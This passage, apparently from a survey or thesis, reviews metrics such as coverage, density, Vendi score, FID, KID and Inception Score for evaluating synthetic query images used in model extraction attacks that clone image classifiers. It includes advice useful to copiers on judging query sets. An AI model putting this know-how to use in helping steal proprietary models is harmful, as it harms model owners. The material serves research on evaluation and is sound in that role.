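A larger $k$ makes the balls larger, so precision and recall both rise. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues chose $k = 3$ after trying several datasets and generators, because it usually kept the scores from saturating at 0 or 1. They used 50,000 images because that was already standard for FID.

Naeem and colleagues instead chose $k$ by calculating the expected density and coverage when the synthetic images come from exactly the same distribution as the real ones. In that case, the distances from a real image $x_i$ to one synthetic image and to the other $N-1$ real images are $N$ numbers in random order. The synthetic image's distance is among the $k$ smallest, and so inside the ball around $x_i$, with probability $k/N$. Over all $N$ real images, a synthetic image therefore falls in $k$ balls on average, which makes the expected density exactly 1.

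For coverage, mix the $N-1$ real distances from $x_i$ with the $M$ synthetic ones. The ball around $x_i$ contains no synthetic image only if the $k$ smallest distances all belong to real images, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{coverage}] = 1 - \frac{(N-1)(N-2)\cdots(N-k)}{(M+N-1)(M+N-2)\cdots(M+N-k)}$$

For large sets of equal size, this is close to $1 - 1/2^k$, the chance of at least one head in $k$ fair coin tosses. It is 0.5 for $k = 1$, 0.875 for $k = 3$ and 0.969 for $k = 5$. Naeem and colleagues recommend $k = 5$ with 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images so that a perfect generator scores above 0.95.

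By this formula, a perfect generator would average a coverage of exactly 1/2 in the worked example, which has six real images, five synthetic ones and $k = 1$. The observed coverage is also 1/2, so it can't reveal that a whole class is missing.

Setting $k$ too large also causes problems. At $k = 3$, the third-nearest neighbour of each real image in the example is in the other class. A synthetic image at 6, halfway between the classes and unlike either, would then lie in all six balls and contribute 2 to the density average, twice the ideal. At $k = 1$, it lies in none. The same problem can arise when the victim has rare classes, because any class with $k$ or fewer real images in the sample gets balls that extend into other classes.

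### Small, large and lopsided query sets

Coverage depends heavily on the ratio between the sizes of the query set and the real set. The query budget determines the first, while the real set is usually a fixed training or test set. Zhuang and colleagues used 500 queries per class, or 5,000 for CIFAR-10. With $k = 5$, the formula above gives 5,000 images drawn from the victim distribution itself an expected coverage of 0.87 against the 10,000 test images, but 0.38 against the 50,000 training images. A reported coverage of 0.38 is therefore hard to interpret without both set sizes.

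A small synthetic set can have an advantage in recall, because its images are far apart and their balls are large. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) gives an extreme case in which the synthetic set is just the two training images that lie farthest apart. At $k = 1$ each ball reaches the other image. No two training images are farther apart than that, so every training image lies inside both balls and recall is 1. Precision is also 1, because the two images are real. Coverage is low, however. An image from the victim distribution falls in only five real balls on average at $k = 5$, so two images would typically cover about 0.1% of a real set of 10,000.

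Kynkäänniemi and colleagues avoided part of the problem by using equal numbers of real and generated images, but they still noticed a milder form of it. When they replaced a random subset of a generator's inputs with the average input, which thinned out the generated images, recall rose slightly.

Using query sets of the same size makes their scores comparable, but it leaves out the effect of quantity. That effect matters in model extraction. Shafran and colleagues made one clone using a tenth of a training set and another using half of it, and the two clones differed by 13 points. The number of queries therefore has to be reported with the scores.

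*A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) reports that density becomes unreliable as the samples grow, and argues that under suitable conditions it tends to 1. A rough calculation shows why. Where the real distribution has probability density $p$, a ball that holds $k$ of $N$ real images has a volume of about $k/(Np)$. A ball of the same size around a synthetic image therefore also holds about $k$ real images. This means that each synthetic image on the support lies in about $k$ of the balls around real images, whether real images are common or rare there. With enough data, density carries the same information as precision and no longer gives a higher score to images that lie where real ones are common.

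### Thin sampling

Set C above had 99.9% of its images in one of ten kinds, yet its support-based recall was 1. Nearest-neighbour recall is no better. Among 10,000 queries from set C, about ten would belong to the other nine kinds, so the fifth-nearest neighbour of each of these ten would have to come from a different kind. If the kinds form well-separated clusters, a ball around each of the ten that reaches its fifth-nearest neighbour is big enough to contain the image's whole cluster, and recall is close to 1.

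Coverage does much better here. It is roughly 0.105, close to the 0.101 that the curve of Sajjadi and colleagues gave for set C at $\lambda = 1$. The main kind accounts for 1,000 of the 10,000 real images, and all of these are covered. The ten stray queries fall in about 50 other balls, which adds about 50 covered images.

Naeem and colleagues used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, as the real data and a second set of real digits in place of synthetic data, then gradually increased the proportion of zeros in the second set. Recall didn't reflect the loss of variety until zeros made up more than 90% of the set, while coverage fell steadily. Evaluators who suspect that a generator favours a few kinds of image should therefore include coverage among the metrics they report.

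Coverage can still be too high, because one synthetic image is enough to cover a ball. If noise replaced half of a perfect set of 10,000 queries, the expected coverage against 10,000 real images would fall only from 0.97 to 0.87.

### Pooled scores and scores per class

In the worked example, the pooled coverage of 1/2 is the average of 1 for the first class and 0 for the second. A query set that covered half of each class would also score 1/2, even though it would give a clone some examples of both classes.

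Kynkäänniemi and colleagues measured precision and recall for BigGAN, a generator trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet, both by class and for the whole dataset. Easy classes such as lemons and broccoli had high precision but very low recall, so the generator had missed much of the variation within them. Several classes known to be hard for BigGAN had lower precision and clearly higher recall. A single curve for the whole dataset doesn't show these opposite patterns. The class and whole-dataset results aren't exactly comparable, however, because each class has only about 1,300 training images and the whole-dataset curve used 50,000.

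The simplest breakdown for an extraction evaluator sorts only the real images by class. The evaluator draws the balls once for the whole real set, then reports the share of each class's real images that are covered. This avoids assigning synthetic images to classes and keeps the full sample for measuring distances.

Sorting the synthetic images by intended class is more doubtful. If a prompt for a lorry produces a convincing car, per-class precision counts the image as a failure. But the victim will probably label it "car", so the clone still trains on a correctly labelled image. Pooled precision correctly counts the image as part of the victim distribution. The mismatch matters only if so many lorry prompts produce cars that the lorry class goes uncovered, which per-class coverage would show.

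### Variety without real data

Recall and coverage measure variety relative to the victim's images. Other scores use only the synthetic images, so a copier with no real data can compute them. The simplest is the average distance between pairs of images in feature space.

Friedman and Dieng proposed a more refined one in *The Vendi Score* (2022). It estimates the effective number of different images in a set. The user chooses a similarity function that equals 1 for identical images and is lower for different ones, and puts the similarities of all $n$ images into an $n \times n$ matrix $K$. *VendiRL* (2025), which applies the score to reinforcement learning, defines it as the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ of $K/n$:

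$$\text{Vendi score} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

The eigenvalues add up to 1, like probabilities. If all the images are identical, one eigenvalue is 1 and the others are 0, so the score is 1. If no image resembles any other, every eigenvalue is $1/n$ and the score is $n$.

Neither score contains information about the target. Using the same real images as in the worked example, we can compare the original synthetic set with a second set at 40, 60, 80 and 100. For the Vendi score, we define the similarity of two images at distance $d$ as $e^{-d}$.

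| | Set at 0.6, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4 | Set at 40, 60, 80, 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average pairwise distance | 0.43 | 33.3 |
| Vendi score (at most 4) | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Precision | 1 | 0 |
| Recall | 1/6 | 0 |
| Density | 2 | 0 |
| Coverage | 1/2 | 0 |

The four images in the second set are as varied as possible, but none falls within the victim distribution, like the handwritten digits that Truong and colleagues sent to a CIFAR-10 victim. A high Vendi score is therefore not evidence of high recall, though readers may assume it is when a paper calls both "diversity".

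Reference-free scores are better suited to finding waste. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family with an adjustable order $q$, where a low order gives more weight to rare items and a high order to common ones. If 50 of 100 queries are copies of one picture and the other 50 are all unlike it and each other, there are 51 distinct pictures. The score is about 33 at order 0.5, about 14 at order 1 (the original Vendi Score) and 2 at infinite order. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* recommends an order between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity and infinite order for detecting duplicates, and advises pairing them with a separate measure of image quality. A copier could use the infinite-order score to notice that half the queries went to one picture, without any images from the victim's data.

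### The 2025 critique

Papers that introduce a new score usually test it on the problem it was designed to fix. In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) collected these tests from the literature, added some of their own and ran all of them on six pairs of scores. They conclude that all current metrics of fidelity (realism) and diversity are flawed.

The tests use artificial data for which the correct behaviour of the scores is known, usually with 1,000 real and 1,000 synthetic points. In one test, a synthetic cloud of points moves through an identical real cloud. A score passes the basic criterion if it rises by at least 0.2 to a peak where the clouds coincide and then falls. A stricter criterion requires the score to be within 0.05 of 1 at the peak and within 0.05 of 0 at both ends. Other tests remove clusters, add new ones, add an outlier or change the sample size.

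Each score was tested against 30 criteria. Density passed 18, the most of any realism score, and precision passed 11. Coverage passed 13, tied with one of its variants for the most of any diversity score, and recall passed 9. Four of the criteria concern problems found mainly in tables of numbers. Without those four, density passed 16 of 26, precision 10, coverage 11 and recall 7.

Many of the failures come from geometry in high dimensions, and image feature vectors often have hundreds or thousands of entries. In a standard Gaussian (bell-curve) cloud with 64 dimensions, a typical point lies about 8 units from the centre. With 1,000 points, its fifth-nearest neighbour is about 9 units away, so for most real points, a ball reaching to that neighbour contains the centre. A much narrower synthetic cloud with the same centre then falls inside nearly every ball. Räisä and colleagues found densities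 of around 200 in such tests, which is the maximum possible with 1,000 real points and $k = 5$. Two identical clouds score about 1. A generator that made only bland, average-looking images could score a high density for the same reason.

Precision has a related fault. If the real points lie on the surface of a sphere and the synthetic points on a smaller sphere inside it, precision can reach 1 in high dimensions even though the two sets share no point. If the synthetic sphere is the outer one, recall can reach 1 instead. One pair of scores in the comparison counters this by taking the smaller of two measurements. Its version of recall is the minimum of ordinary recall and coverage, which would replace 5/6 with 1/2 in the worked example with the outlier. The pair passed the sphere test but failed several basic tests in which clusters were dropped.

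No score came close to passing a test with two overlapping cubes. The cubes share a fifth of their volume, so precision and recall should both be 0.2. In 64 dimensions, shifting a unit cube by 0.025 along each side is enough to reduce the overlap to a fifth. This moves the cube a total distance of about 0.2, while two random points in it are typically 3.3 apart. The failure may be harmless in extraction, because a classifier would probably classify a point the same way after such a small shift.

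All the scores failed a more worrying test, in which the real and synthetic clouds are six standard deviations apart in one dimension and identical in up to 1,000 others. With 1,000 identical dimensions, the gap raises the typical distance between a real and a synthetic point by less than 1%, from about 44.7 to 45.1. If the one differing dimension recorded whether a road-sign photograph was taken by day or by night, a query set without any night scenes could score almost as well as a complete one.

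Image features are more complicated than the spheres and cubes in these tests, but Räisä and colleagues argue that a score that fails in simple settings is unlikely to work in complicated ones, where several of these problems may occur together. This is a fair warning, but counting failures doesn't show how often each one arises with real query sets. Their practical advice is more useful. They consider none of the scores suitable for judging whether a set is good in absolute terms, and they urge anyone comparing sets to check how much the result depends on sample size. In their checklist, they recommend precision for detecting dropped or invented clusters but advise against it when outliers matter. People evaluating extraction attacks often have both concerns, which is a reason to compute several scores and see whether they agree.

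### A repair and its limits

Salvy and colleagues wrote their paper partly in reply. Their *clipped density* limits the ball around each real image to the median radius and each synthetic image's contribution to 1, so that a few images in crowded regions can't make up for poor ones elsewhere. In the worked example, the contributions of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 0 become 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the average falls from 1.6 to 0.8. They then divide by the score that the real images get when measured against each other, and cap the result at 1.

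*Clipped coverage* gives a real image full credit if its ball contains at least $k$ synthetic images, and partial credit for fewer. A correction based on the expected score then makes the result fall linearly as junk replaces good images. In a test that mixed noise into a set of real CIFAR-10 images, clipped coverage was the only diversity score that fell linearly. A clipped score of 0.7 is meant to indicate that a set is as good as a mix of 70% real images and 30% junk, an absolute interpretation of the kind Räisä and colleagues found missing.

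The improvement was small on the critics' benchmark. When Salvy and colleagues reran it, clipped density passed 19 of the 30 criteria against 17 for ordinary density, and clipped coverage passed 14 against 13 for ordinary coverage. A lead of one or two passes means little, because the benchmark's random seeds change from session to session, and seven outcomes in the rerun differed from the published ones. Salvy and colleagues also dispute four of clipped coverage's failures. In two, it scored 0.947 and 0.941, just below the required 0.95. In the other two, the score fell when some of a fixed number of synthetic points went to invented clusters. They consider this correct behaviour because the real clusters then receive fewer points. If all four were counted as passes, clipped coverage would still fail 12 criteria.

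The stronger evidence comes from images, where clipping removed the undeserved lead of ResFlow and the models ranked near it. On three of four datasets, both clipped scores also correlated above 0.8 with how often people mistook generated images for real ones. On the fourth, a set of faces, neither score correlated significantly.

Absolute clipped density scores still need to be read with care. The best CIFAR-10 generators scored about 0.4, which Salvy and colleagues interpret as equivalent to 40% good images and 60% bad ones. The bad images in their calibration were noise, whereas a generated image can fall just outside every ball and still show a recognisable frog. Clipped density counts both as zero, but a victim's label for the frog is likely to help train the clone far more than its label for the noise.

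## Fréchet Inception Distance, Inception Score and the choice of feature space

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) summarizes each image set by the mean and covariance of its feature vectors, then measures the distance between the two summaries. It uses no balls and requires no choice of $k$. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced FID as a more consistent replacement for the Inception Score, an earlier measure that needs no real images. FID is still the dominant score for image generators, and research on model extraction has adopted both FID and the Inception Score.

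### The two terms of FID

An evaluator passes the real and synthetic images through Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet's thousand classes, and keeps the 2,048 numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. Write $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ for the mean and covariance matrix of the real features, and $\mu_s$ and $\Sigma_s$ for those of the synthetic ones. Then

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_s \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_s - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_s)^{1/2}\Big)$$

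The first term is the squared distance between the two averages, so it grows as the average features of the synthetic images move away from those of the real images. The second term compares the spread of the features using the two covariance matrices. A covariance matrix holds the variance of each feature and a measure of how each pair of features varies together, and the trace, $\operatorname{Tr}$, adds up the entries on the diagonal. The term is zero if the two matrices are equal. If the features are uncorrelated in both sets, it is the squared difference between the two sets' standard deviations for each feature, summed over all features.

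Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) explain in *Rethinking FID* that if both sets of features follow Gaussian distributions, FID is the smallest average squared distance that the points of one distribution must move to produce the other. For other distributions, this distance can be larger than FID but never smaller. Sampling error aside, a low FID is therefore weaker evidence that the distributions match than a high FID is that they differ.

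### Equal scores for different faults

With a single feature, the formula becomes $(\mu_r - \mu_s)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_s)^2$, where $\sigma$ is a standard deviation. The table compares three Gaussian synthetic sets with a real feature that is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Since a Gaussian has no edge, the table uses the central 95% of each distribution as its region.

| Synthetic set | FID | Synthetic images in the real region | Real images in the synthetic region |
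|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted: mean 0.5, deviation 1 | 0.25 | 92% | 92% |
| Narrowed: mean 0, deviation 0.5 | 0.25 | over 99% | 67% |
| Widened: mean 0, deviation 1.5 | 0.25 | 81% | over 99% |

The narrowed set has almost perfect precision but misses a third of the real images, while the widened set has the opposite fault. Lost recall raises the bound on the clone's disagreement more than lost precision does, so the three sets offer different guarantees for extraction, yet they all have the same FID. Chen (2026) points out in *What FID Hides* that FID also stays the same if the real and synthetic sets are swapped, so it can't show which of the two is more varied.

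FID also depends only on the mean and covariance of each distribution. If half the synthetic images lie at −1 and half at 1, their mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1 match those of the real images. FID is then exactly zero, although no synthetic image lies near 0, where real images are most common. Real features do depart from a Gaussian distribution. Jayasumana and colleagues applied three standard normality tests to the Inception features of 30,000 photographs, and all three decisively rejected normality. They had expected this because a network that separates a thousand classes should produce at least a thousand clusters.

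Chen started from 512 noise images and adjusted their pixels only to match the mean and covariance of their Inception features to those of ImageNet photographs. The resulting images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, lower than the 58.6 scored by 512 real photographs.

### Small query sets

The photographs in that experiment scored badly because there were only 512 of them. If $N$ real and $M$ synthetic images come from the same distribution, with covariance $\Sigma$, the two sample averages still differ by chance. Their expected squared distance is

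$$\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)\left(\frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{M}\right)$$

Sampling error pushes the first term of FID, the squared distance between the feature means, upwards on average. Estimating the covariance matrices adds more error, since each contains about 2.1 million distinct entries. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, note that a reliable estimate takes far more than 2,048 images. When Chen compared two separate sets of real CIFAR-10 images, FID was 24.3 with 2,000 images in each set and 1.99 with 25,000.

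Query budgets are often small enough for FID's sample-size bias to matter. An attacker who drew 2,000 queries from the victim distribution could get a worse FID than one who sent 50,000 mediocre synthetic images. FID for a single class is even less reliable. With the 500 queries per class that Zhuang and colleagues used, the sample covariance matrix of the 2,048-dimensional features has rank at most 499.

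Jayasumana and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the bias also depends on the generator, so changing the sample size can reverse a ranking. That work proposed computing FID at several sample sizes and extrapolating to an infinite sample. A simpler precaution is to cut all query sets to the same size and report the FID of real, held-out images at that size. This makes the comparison fairer but doesn't remove the part of the bias that varies between generators.

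### Distances based on kernels

One alternative measures similarity between pairs of images without fitting a Gaussian to either set. It requires a *kernel*, a function $k$ that gives a high value to similar feature vectors. With $x$ and $x'$ drawn from the real images and $y$ and $y'$ from the synthetic ones, the squared *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

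The Kernel Inception Distance adds the average similarity within each set of images and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. If the sets match, the terms cancel. It has an unbiased estimator at any sample size, so small query sets do not look systematically worse than large ones.

The choice of kernel determines which differences between distributions are detected. The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) uses a degree-three polynomial kernel on Inception features. Chen notes that its true value is zero whenever the two distributions have the same moments up to the third. The set split between −1 and 1 meets that condition. A Gaussian kernel, $e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$, also detects differences in higher moments. With $\sigma = 1$, it gives the split set a squared MMD of 0.044, close to the shifted set's 0.047.

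Jayasumana and colleagues combined the Gaussian kernel with features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions, to make CMMD. They tested it on images from a full run of a text-to-image model and images from a run stopped early to reduce quality. Human raters preferred the full run in 92.5% of comparisons and the shortened run in 6.9%. CMMD also gave the full run a better score (0.721 against 0.951, where lower is better), but FID gave the shortened run a better score (18.42 against 21.40), as did KID. This is one comparison within one model. Because CMMD changes both the kernel and the features, the comparison can't show which of them made the difference.

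The features are the more likely cause. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) compared 41 image generators and found that FID's formula and a kernel distance ranked them almost identically when both used the same feature network. For an extraction evaluator with a small query set, the main reason to use a kernel distance is that its estimate is unbiased. An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise, however. In Chen's simulations with 100 features and 100 points per set, a test based on KID detected a narrowing of 5% to 25% in fewer than a quarter of runs.

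A kernel distance is still one number, and *CADMA* (2026) criticises both CMMD and FID because a better score could come from realism, diversity or both. Chen's proposal, ZID, adds a direction by comparing how similar the images are within each set and labelling the synthetic set under-dispersed if its images are too alike. To test whether a difference could be due to chance, it shuffles the labels "real" and "synthetic" many times and recomputes the score. ZID gave the optimised noise 17.2 and the genuine photographs 0.86. It also detected the loss of variety in two generators at high *guidance*, a setting that ties images more closely to the requested class. Copiers who use text-to-image models must also choose this setting, so such a warning would be useful to them, though the evidence so far comes from the paper that proposes the method.

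### The Inception Score

The Inception Score uses a classifier's predictions instead of its features. Let $p(x)$ be the list of class probabilities for image $x$ and $\bar{p}$ the average of these lists over the synthetic set. The entropy $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$ is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. The score is

$$\text{IS} = \exp\Big(H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} H\big(p(y_j)\big)\Big)$$

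where $y_1, \dots, y_M$ are the synthetic images. With ten classes it runs from 1 to 10. It reaches 10 when every prediction is certain and all classes are equally common. If the classifier instead splits each answer evenly between two classes, and the classes still balance overall, the score is $\exp(\ln 10 - \ln 2) = 5$.

This formula does not use the victim's images. Ten images that look nothing like them score a perfect 10 if each is confidently assigned to a different class. A query set containing 500 copies of each also scores 10, because repetition within a class changes neither entropy. Generated images can also score higher than real ones. Yang and colleagues measured 232 for real ImageNet photographs and up to 399 for generated images.

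Another drawback of the Inception Score in model extraction is that it penalises images the victim classifies with low confidence, although soft labels for these borderline images are especially informative. Its advantage is that an attacker can compute it by using the victim as the classifier. If the victim returns only hard labels, each prediction has zero entropy and the score reduces to the exponential of the entropy of the labels across all images.

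### What *ES Attack* measured

In *ES Attack*, Yuan, Ding and colleagues (2020) applied both scores to query images. Their method alternates between training the clone on the victim's outputs and adjusting synthetic images until the clone classifies them in a chosen way. They compared the finished images with auxiliary images from another public dataset. They reported that the synthetic images had an Inception Score 60.58% higher and an FID 27.64% lower, averaged over six settings, and concluded that these images had better quality and diversity. They also noted that people could not recognise the synthetic images.

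These results are compatible because Yuan and colleagues computed both scores with the victim model instead of Inception. They took the Inception Score from the victim's predictions and FID from its second-to-last layer. A low FID here means that two image sets produce similar activations in the victim, but the images may still look different to a person.

The reported averages of 60.58% and 27.64% are doubtful because the values printed in the paper average about 48% and 18%. The two rows for victims with the larger of two architectures are identical, although one victim classifies CIFAR-10 and the other house numbers. The two rows for the smaller architecture differ only in the auxiliary data. At least some of these figures are probably copying errors. The results for MNIST digits and for KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, show no sign of such errors. The table lists them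 beside the clone accuracies from the better of the paper's two methods of generating images.

| Victim's data | Query images | Inception Score | FID | Clone accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Auxiliary | 4.22 | 274.80 | 98.96% |
| MNIST | Synthetic | 4.63 | 257.55 | 92.03% |
| KMNIST | Auxiliary | 4.75 | 1,073.92 | 59.43% |
| KMNIST | Synthetic | 4.70 | 962.47 | 90.37% |

On MNIST, the synthetic images had a better FID and Inception Score but produced the worse clone. On KMNIST, they had a slightly lower Inception Score and a 10% lower FID, and clone accuracy was 31 points higher. An evaluator could not have predicted the size or even the direction of the effect on the clone from either score.

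### What different networks ignore

FID, the kernel distances and the nearest-neighbour scores cannot detect differences between images that their feature network does not capture. Common choices for this network include Inception, CLIP and DINOv2, which was trained without labels on a large image collection.

| Source of features | Training material | What the features tend to miss | Who can run it |
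|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | About 1 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes | Content unrelated to those classes; fine texture | Anyone |
| CLIP | 400 million images with captions | Details that captions rarely mention; fine texture | Anyone |
| DINOv2 | A large image collection without labels | Some local faults in objects | Anyone |
| Victim's last hidden layer | The victim's own training data | Much of what doesn't affect the victim's answers | The owner, or an evaluator who has the model itself |

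An attacker can run the three public networks but, without the victim's images, still can't compute FID.

Stein and colleagues mapped the parts of an image that most affect the distance under each network. Inception's most important regions usually lay outside the face in portraits and covered a single object in bedrooms. CLIP's were concentrated on a few features, such as eyes, lips or beds. DINOv2 responded to the main objects and to the structure of the whole image. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *TRIG*, found that Inception and CLIP features hardly changed when they suppressed fine detail in images. They built a texture-sensitive measure from a network trained to tell real textures from synthetic ones. Texture could matter in extraction because a clone may learn to rely on surface patterns that the generator produces and real photographs lack.

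A feature network can also be a poor fit for images unlike those it was trained on. According to *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026), earlier experiments showed that FID depends on how well the generated images match the ImageNet classes, which can mislead on a dataset of faces. *M3-Score* (2026), which deals with medical scans, makes a similar point about KID and adds that CLIP was also trained on natural images. For a victim model that classifies X-rays, none of the networks in the first three rows of the table is an obvious choice.

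How the images are prepared also affects the result. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that resizing and compression alone can change FID. This matters for a CIFAR-10 victim, because its images are 32 pixels wide and Inception takes inputs 299 pixels wide. Synthetic images may be much larger than the victim's. An evaluator should first reduce them to the size that the victim receives, then enlarge both sets in the same way.

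### Agreement with human judgement

The main argument for DINOv2 is based on human judgments. Stein and colleagues paid more than 1,000 participants to judge whether images were real or generated, collecting 207,000 answers. On three of their four datasets, no common score based on Inception features correlated strongly with how often people mistook generated images for real ones. Diffusion models, the type behind Stable Diffusion, made the most convincing images overall, but FID tended to give better scores to an older type of generator. Replacing Inception with DINOv2 removed most of this discrepancy.

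The exception was CIFAR-10, where Inception-based scores did follow human judgement. Most extraction papers use this dataset, so the case against FID may be weaker there than for victims trained on larger photographs. Human error rates measure realism, not variety. Stein and colleagues found that the DINOv2 version of FID also puts more emphasis on realism. A generator with strong guidance scored very well despite reduced variety within each class. An evaluator who switches to DINOv2 therefore still needs a separate measure of recall or coverage.

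More recent generators have made Inception's limits clearer. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned generators to minimise the Fréchet distance directly, using one or several feature networks. The generator that people liked best had an FID of 0.77 against ImageNet's training images, while real validation images scored 1.68. It also beat the real images on precision (0.77 against 0.75) and recall (0.68 against 0.66), yet people still preferred the real photographs.

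Raw distances are not comparable between networks. *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) gives the score of real validation images as 1.68 with Inception, 5.60 with CLIP and 14.19 with DINOv2. A distance of 5 would thus be poor under Inception and better than real under CLIP. Yang and colleagues therefore divide each distance by the corresponding value for real images, so that 1 means as close as genuine photographs. They tuned one generator in several ways and obtained these ratios:

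| Generator | Inception | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 1.98 | 10.13 | 23.30 |
| Tuned to match Inception features | 0.48 | 7.52 | 21.07 |
| Tuned to match DINOv2 features | 2.91 | 2.11 | 15.83 |

Tuning on Inception features made the images seem twice as close as real ones under Inception, with only modest gains under other feature spaces. Tuning on DINOv2 features made FID worse but gave a larger improvement under CLIP, which neither tuning used.

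The same effect can occur with DINOv2. In *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) tuned a generator on DINOv2 features alone until its distance was 1.01 times that of real images. Its lizards became hard to distinguish from photographs, but its typewriters still had implausible keyboards. They conclude that no single network is enough and average over 14 of them. Similarly, *Generate in Reconstruction Space, Match in Semantic Space* (2026) reports that a generator trained with features derived from Inception did well on FID but was weak on nearly every score computed with CLIP or DINOv2. For the same reason, *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) checks its FID results with a distance based on DINO, DINOv2's predecessor.

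If a generator's developers tuned it on Inception features, its images may have a misleadingly low FID wherever they are used. This includes a copier's query set, even if the copier hasn't manipulated anything.

### The victim's own features

Using features from the victim's last hidden layer avoids some of these problems. The victim computes its output from that layer alone, so two images with the same features there get the same output. Distances in this space leave out many differences that don't affect the output, such as a faint pattern in the corner of every synthetic image. They also work for X-rays or satellite images if the victim itself works well on them.

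The first drawback is circularity. *ES Attack* adjusts images until the clone, which imitates the victim, gives a chosen answer. As the clone improves, the images should produce activity in the victim more like that produced by real examples of a class, whatever the images look like. A good score is then partly a sign that the optimisation worked, as a low FID is for a generator tuned on Inception features.

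Another problem is that the clone may respond to things that the victim ignores. Suppose the victim is a road-sign classifier that ignores brightness, and all stop signs in the query set appear at dusk and all other signs at noon. There may be no gap between these queries and real photographs in the victim's features. The clone could still learn to recognise stop signs by the dark sky, and would then fail at midday. This is why the discrepancy in domain adaptation theory covers every classifier that the clone's network could become, not only the victim.

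The scale also changes from one victim to the next. Yuan and colleagues obtained an FID of 3.31 for synthetic images on a CIFAR-10 victim and 962.47 on a KMNIST victim, but comparing these figures does not show which query set was better. Dividing by the distance for real images helps here too, provided that the victim was not trained on those images, since its features may be atypical for its training data.

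Measuring the distance in both the victim's features and those of a public network such as DINOv2 is more informative than using either alone. A low distance in the victim's features and a high one under DINOv2 suggests that the images are unrealistic but still produce the right responses in the victim. The reverse suggests that the images look realistic but lack something the victim relies on, such as the correct viewpoint in satellite images.

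### Usefulness for training a classifier

Human judgement is an indirect test of images for model extraction, because the images only have to train a good clone. *Training-Free Metrics for Synthetic Object Detection Data* (2026) argues more generally that image scores are designed to measure realism instead of usefulness for a later task. A feature network whose scores match human judgements of realism is not necessarily the best one for choosing training images.

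*Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) compares FID under Inception and under DINOv2 as a way to choose such images. Classifiers were trained on images from the generator settings that each version of FID ranked best, then scored with a class-averaged F-score that gives more weight to missed cases than to false alarms. With one classifier architecture, selection by Inception FID reached 0.511 and selection by DINOv2 FID reached 0.485, against 0.475 for random selection, over 30 repetitions. With another architecture, both again beat random selection, but the Inception version led by only 0.008, which could be chance.

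This is evidence against adopting DINOv2 as a universal default just because it agrees better with people. However, the evidence comes from ordinary classifiers trained on lesion images, not clones trained on a victim model's outputs. The two versions of FID also differed in only one choice, the guidance setting, so the experiment compares two sets of generated images as much as two feature networks.

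## What the victim's labels say about the query images

The victim labels every query, and these labels are enough to compute two scores, prompt consistency and *label entropy*. Label entropy measures how evenly the labels of a whole query set are spread over the classes. Computing both scores takes almost no extra work, since the attacker needs the labels to train the clone anyway. Neither score can detect differences between images that don't change their labels, so neither can replace recall.

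### Prompt consistency

To score a prompt meant to produce class $c$, Zhuang and colleagues generate $M$ images $x_1, \dots, x_M$, send them to the victim and count how many come back with that class:

$$\text{prompt consistency} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\big(V(x_i)=c\big)$$

Zhuang and colleagues assume that if a prompt captures what the victim has learned about a class, the victim will consistently assign the resulting images to that class. Hard labels are enough to check this. They also assume that consistent labels mean the images more closely resemble the victim's data. That second assumption needs evidence, because a classifier assigns a class to every image, even one unlike anything in its training data.

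The score quickly reveals some mistakes. In one run on PASCAL VOC, the attacker's sample photograph for the class "person" also showed a prominent dog. The first prompt derived from it produced pictures of dogs and had a consistency score of 0. A later prompt without the dog features scored 1.

Other mistakes are hard to see by reading the prompt. Zhuang and colleagues gave InstructBLIP, a model that describes images in words, a sample image and a class name from the EuroSAT satellite data and had it write prompts. The victim put only 8.8% of the images generated from "An aerial view of a residential area" in the residential class, although the prompt seems to suit satellite pictures of housing. The prompt found by their own search reached 71.0%. Over all ten classes, the victim put an average of 41.0% of the images from InstructBLIP's prompts in the intended class, and the resulting clone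 had 55.2% accuracy. The searched prompts averaged 73.7% and led to a clone with 65.9% accuracy. Many of the searched prompts are strings of words that mean little to a person, so a copier could hardly have chosen between the two sets by judgement alone.

### What ten images can show

Zhuang and colleagues set $M$ to 10. If a prompt's true consistency is 0.7, the standard error of the estimate is

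$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{10}} \approx 0.14$$

If two prompts have true values of 0.6 and 0.8 and each is scored on ten images, the worse prompt gets the higher score about 11% of the time, and the two tie another 12% of the time. This may be good enough for a search that compares many prompts and can tolerate some errors, but ten images are weak evidence about any single prompt.

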